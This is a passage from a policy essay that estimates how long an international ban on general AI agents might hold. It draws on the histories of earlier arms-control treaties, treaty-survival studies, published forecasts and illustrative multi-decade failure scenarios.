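Nobody will know p, the yearly risk that the regime fails. Suppose a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The regime's chance of lasting 30 years is 74% if p is 1% and 4% if p is 10%, so she should average these and estimate 39%. If she averaged the risks instead and used 5.5%, she would get only 18%. After ten years without a failure, she should think it 72% likely that p is 1%, because a regime with a 10% yearly risk would probably have failed by then.

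### Why the yearly chance would change

Treaties are easier to leave at certain times. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the battleships of five naval powers, bound its members until the end of 1936 and required two years' notice to withdraw. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Elections can also create opportunities to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recounts how the United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it, and began leaving again four years later. Finke also warns that AI companies that expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for what they will do once it ends.

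Advances in technology would probably raise the risk. In Gan's model, more computing power shortens the response window, and cheaper training puts agents within reach of more people. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, rivals who don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks an agreement that simply tried to hold for fifty years would probably fall apart.

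A rising risk that the regime will fail can be hard to notice early. If the risk started at 1% a year and doubled every five years, the regime would have an 86% chance of lasting ten years but only a 3% chance of lasting thirty. Lasting ten years would therefore be weak evidence that the regime would last thirty.

The rule could also become outdated. IISS, a London research institute for security policy, observes that this happens to many arms-control agreements if they survive long enough. A definition of "general agent" written for the systems of 2027 may not fit those of 2045, and every member would have to accept the new wording.

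Other changes would lower the risk. Inspectors would gain experience, companies that once sold agents would find other business, and better predictors would give customers less reason to want an agent. One of Plan A's authors guesses that a deal which lets AI improve would be more stable than a complete halt, because better AI could help members develop technology to maintain the deal. He isn't confident, since progress might also destabilise it. A predictor-only regime would get some of this benefit and some of the instability.

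### What happened to earlier regimes

Seven earlier agreements give a rough idea of how such arrangements end. They are only indirect evidence, because none of them restricted software.

| Regime | In force | Main known or alleged violations | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Several members built heavier cruisers than the treaty allowed, from the 1920s | No inspectors. In 1936 the British found that an Italian cruiser under repair at Gibraltar was overweight |
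| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | Iraq's secret enrichment in the 1980s; North Korea's plutonium and its withdrawal in 2003 | Inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war; samples from North Korean sites in 1992 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | A large secret Soviet programme, from the start | A defector in 1989; President Yeltsin's admission in 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Syria's undeclared weapons and its attacks after joining in 2013; nerve-agent poisonings blamed on Russia, which denies them | Investigators' samples, witnesses and victims |
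| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | 1988–2019 | A Russian missile that the United States says exceeded the range limit, tested from about 2008; Russia denied it | American intelligence |
| New START on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Russia refused inspections and suspended its participation in 2023 | Russia announced it |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals | Since 1989 | New production of a banned gas, CFC-11, largely in eastern China after 2012 | Air samples, published in 2018 |

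By the end of 2026 these regimes had been in force for about 232 years in total, and three of them had ended. That is a rate of about 1.3% a year, which would give a new regime a 68% chance of lasting thirty years. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three endings. A standard 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 0.3% to 3.8%, so the thirty-year chance could be from 32% to 92%.

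The yearly rate also depends on which treaties are counted. Adding the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range missiles, would raise it to 1.5%. The treaty resembles a ban on agents because both sides gave up a possible military advantage from future technology. It lasted almost thirty years, from October 1972 until the United States left in June 2002.

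A treaty's legal lifetime can also be misleading. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force after 51 years, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale for its first 14 years before a defector exposed much of the programme. All seven regimes suffered a serious violation, or a credible allegation of one, within 25 years. Based on the approximate dates in the table, the first came after about 12 years on average, which implies a risk of roughly 8% a year. If the first such violation always ended a regime, the chance of a regime lasting 30 years would be only about 8%.

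Most of those violations were not fatal, so 8% is too pessimistic for a regime whose members could respond in time. But 68% is too optimistic, because it counts a treaty as healthy until someone formally ends it. Russia suspended New START, for example, because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes the treaty as a hollow shell for the three years before it expired.

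A regime can also outlive its treaties. A series of agreements limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons, and new ones replaced most of those that ended. When New START expired in February 2026, the two countries had no agreed limits on these weapons for the first time in over fifty years (Messmer, 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*). A predictor-only regime might likewise survive the end of its first treaty if nobody built a powerful agent before members agreed on the next one.

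### How general agents differ

The seven regimes covered things that differ from general agents in ways that affect how easily a ban holds. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| What the regime limits | Visibility | Cost of entry | Substitutes | Military value | Could one violation be decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | High | Very high | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft | High | No |
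| Nuclear weapons in new countries | Medium | High | Protection by a nuclear ally | Very high | Unlikely |
| Biological weapons | Low | Fairly low | Other weapons | Doubtful, because they are hard to control | Possibly |
| Chemical weapons | Low to medium | Fairly low | Explosives | Low against protected troops | No |
| Medium-range missiles on land | High once deployed | High | Missiles on ships and aircraft | High | No |
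| Long-range nuclear weapons | High | Very high | Weapons still allowed under the limits | Very high | No |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Medium, because air samples show emissions | Low | Good and often cheap | Very low | No |
| General agents | High for large training runs, low for small ones and for use | High at first, then falling | Predictors and narrow agents for much of the work | High | Possibly |

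Biological weapons are the closest match to general agents, since a laboratory can hide them and the same equipment makes vaccines. Many military officers doubted that such weapons would be useful, yet the Soviet Union developed them despite a treaty, which had no inspectors. Few doubt that general agents would be useful, so a similar treaty would be unlikely to stop a government from building them.

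The Montreal Protocol shows how much substitutes help an agreement hold. Companies could sell other chemicals, so most had little to gain from cheating. When some factories cheated, monitoring stations in other countries detected the gas. Predictors and narrow agents would replace part of what general agents do, but a running agent releases nothing that a distant station could measure.

Substitutes can also weaken a rule. The Washington treaty limited the number of battleships but allowed any number of cruisers under 10,000 tons. Navies then built many cruisers close to that limit. Companies and armies under a predictor-only regime would probably make their narrow agents as broad as their licences allowed.

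The last column shows the biggest difference between agents and the regulated weapons. While the NPT survived North Korea's bomb because one small arsenal didn't let North Korea dominate everyone else, a predictor-only regime might not survive one successful breakout. A forecaster should therefore estimate the risk of open withdrawal from the record of formal endings, and the risk of secret programmes from the less encouraging record of hidden violations, then lower the second estimate to account for the chance that others would respond in time.

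### What studies of treaties can show

Researchers sometimes use survival analysis to study how long agreements last. Doctors use the same method to compare how long patients live after different treatments. It can include agreements that are still in force, since a treaty that has lasted 29 years so far is also evidence of how long treaties last.

Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares two kinds of American agreement. Treaties, which need the Senate's consent, last longer than executive agreements, which the president can conclude without it. The analysis suggests that the political difficulty of winning that consent explains the difference. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* similarly describes legally binding treaties as the most stable form of arms control, because they are comparatively hard to leave. It notes that the ABM Treaty guided American missile-defence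 policy for more than two decades. A predictor-only regime would last longer as a treaty approved by the Senate than as an executive agreement, though Senate approval would be much harder to get.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines withdrawals from 1815 to 2014. It finds that losing one member can have no effect on how long an organisation lasts, while several departures raise the risk that it ends. The departure of a region's dominant power can lead to reforms that strengthen the organisation. These findings would apply to a small country's exit from a predictor-only regime, but they would not apply well to an exit by the United States or China, because either could build general agents while the organisation was reforming.

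All such studies face a selection problem, because states sign treaties they expect to keep. A landlocked country would keep a promise not to build battleships, but we couldn't infer from this that the same promise would restrain a naval power. Governments also tend to reject agreements that they expect to break or find too burdensome, so those agreements never enter the data. Coe and Vaynman's work on the rarity of arms control suggests that many rivals are in this position. The survival rate of signed treaties is therefore probably higher than we should expect for a ban on general agents, which would require countries to give up a great deal.

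The selection problem affects Nyarko's comparison too. Presidents may send the Senate the agreements that already have broad support, and broad support would make an agreement last longer whatever its legal form. Isolating the effect of legal form would require similar agreements that took different forms for reasons unrelated to how long they would last.

How members settle disputes may matter as much as the legal form. Deep Cuts says that the INF Treaty's commission was ineffective at resolving complaints about violations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments either. In one episode of its story, the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree to ban a risky training method. Like Wildeford, the critic doubts that a violation would be as easy to recognise as a missile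 launch. Plan A's planners replied that they would welcome a better procedure and that even their loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. A regime meant to last thirty years would need a firmer procedure, since members would probably have many such arguments.

### Published forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a forecast for a predictor-only regime. The closest forecasts are mostly about whether governments will agree to limit AI at all.

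Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo on 27–28 July 2026, reported that Plan A's planners gave it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it did happen. Plan A would let companies keep building agents, so these figures are of little use for judging a ban.

One of the plan's authors puts the chance that such a deal would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide error bars, and thinks the two outcomes are about equally likely. If the risk were constant, it would be 8–10% a year, and the deal would have only a 5–8% chance of avoiding both outcomes for thirty years. Its chance of avoiding dissolution alone would be 26–32%. These thirty-year figures may be too pessimistic, because the first five years could be the most dangerous.

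In October 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave a 20% chance that both countries would belong to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. A treaty that only monitored AI would count. The forecasts predate the incidents and summit of 2026, so they may be out of date.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had a stricter question, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*. In March 2026, it showed a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium before 2034, but this is weak evidence because the market apparently had only nine traders. A moratorium could also qualify if it stopped all frontier systems, including predictors, or if governments planned to lift it after a year.

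Forecasters doubted that companies would stop on their own. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. In June 2025, the 85 forecasters gave this a 2.5% chance. OpenAI's pause of some training in the summer of 2026 came too late to count against the forecast, but it shows how quickly serious incidents can change what a company is willing to do.

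Surveys are even less direct evidence. Finke considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, where polls exist, but notes that there is little data for most countries. People who tell a pollster that AI should slow down might change their minds if their employer lost its AI agents, and few polls could show whether they would still want the limits twenty years later.

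There is also little expert opinion on how long the regime would hold. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Finke suggests asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks they fear and which safety methods they find promising, and expects many contradictory answers at first. A better survey would describe a predictor-only regime, list what people would lose under it, and ask for the chance that it would fail in each decade.

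Forecasting platforms could also split the question into parts that resolve sooner, such as whether the United States and China will let each other's inspectors into a data centre before 2030, or whether a treaty both have ratified will still bind them five years later. The answers would help forecasters revise their estimates of the yearly risk well before the thirty years were over.

### Three scenarios

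The regime could fail in at least three ways. A government could complete a decisive breakout in secret. Cheaper training could let someone outside any government programme build a powerful agent on hardware that nobody monitors. Or a major power could withdraw openly and build one. The chance of surviving a year is

(1 − risk from secret programmes) × (1 − risk from cheaper training) × (1 − risk from withdrawal)

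and the thirty-year chance comes from multiplying the results for all thirty years. Every input in the table is illustrative. Where a cell gives three risks, they apply to the first, second and third decade.

| Yearly risk of failure | Weak verification | Strong verification, growing computing power | Strong verification, capped computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret state programmes | 4% | 0.5%, 1.5%, 3% | 0.5%, 0.5%, 1% |
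| Cheaper training | 1%, 4%, 8% | 0.5%, 2%, 5% | 0.5%, 1%, 2% |
| Open withdrawal | 3% | 2% | 2.5% |
| **Chance of lasting 10 years** | 44% | 74% | 70% |
| **Chance of lasting 20 years** | 14% | 42% | 47% |
| **Chance of lasting 30 years** | 3% | 15% | 27% |

For example, with strong verification and growing computing power, the regime has a 73.9% chance of surviving the first decade. If it does, it has a 57.4% chance of surviving the second, and then a 36.1% chance of surviving the third. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of surviving all three decades.

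The assumed withdrawal rates start from the historical 1.3% a year and are higher because agents are worth more to an army than most of what the earlier treaties banned, and because of the selection problem. Weak verification adds to the risk, since governments that suspect each other have more reason to leave. A cap on computing power also adds to it in this example, because it would make predictors more expensive and members might resent that. This makes the capped regime slightly less likely than the uncapped one to last ten years, though it is much more likely to last thirty.

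Removing one risk at a time shows how much each contributes to the result.

| Risk removed | Weak verification | Strong verification, growing computing power | Strong verification, capped computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 15% | 27% |
| Secret state programmes | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Cheaper training | 12% | 33% | 38% |
| Open withdrawal | 8% | 28% | 57% |

In the first two scenarios, removing the risk from cheaper training most improves the regime's chance of lasting thirty years. When computing power is capped, removing the risk of open withdrawal makes by far the largest difference. Better inspections can only partly reduce that risk, because a government that leaves openly isn't hiding anything. Even if every technical control worked perfectly, a 2% annual risk of withdrawal would leave the regime with only a 55% chance of lasting thirty years.

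Some people would choose a lower risk for the capped case. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one contributor to the scenario guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could, in many cases, provide 15 to 30 years of delay by themselves. The capped regime in the table has an even chance of lasting about 18 years, which is within that range, but both figures are guesses.

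The scenarios also treat the three risks as independent. A war over Taiwan could lead one government to withdraw and another to start a secret programme in the same month. If each risk were just as likely but the failures tended to happen together, the regime would last somewhat longer on average, because more of the failures would fall in the same years.

### How exit rules change the estimate

Drafters can influence the risk of withdrawal through the treaty's exit clause. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI run for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Members could then adopt those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it. This suits an agreement that is supposed to end once AI is safe, but a predictor-only regime with five-year terms would need five renewals to last thirty years. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success,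 the chance of all five succeeding would be 59%.

The treaty could instead forbid withdrawal for its first fifteen years, much as the Washington treaty did early on. In the capped scenario, this would raise the chance of lasting thirty years from 27% to 39% if every member obeyed the ban and the risk of withdrawal afterwards stayed at 2.5% a year. But if frustrated members were twice as likely to leave once they could, the chance would fall back to 27%.

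Leaving out the exit clause would not make the regime permanent either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally can't leave a treaty without an exit clause unless they intended to allow withdrawal or all agree to it. They can still appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but thinks a likely one is a non-member country gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have. Finke also warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate the agreement, and that some states would refuse to sign it.

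A long notice period may be easier to accept. Finke recommends four months, roughly how long the fastest large AI data centre so far took to build, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider who had just obtained enough chips. That is shorter than most notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months. Twelve months seems better under a predictor-only regime, because the remaining members would have no agents of their own and would need the time to strengthen their defences. The notice period would help them much less if the departing government had begun converting its predictors into agents before it gave notice.
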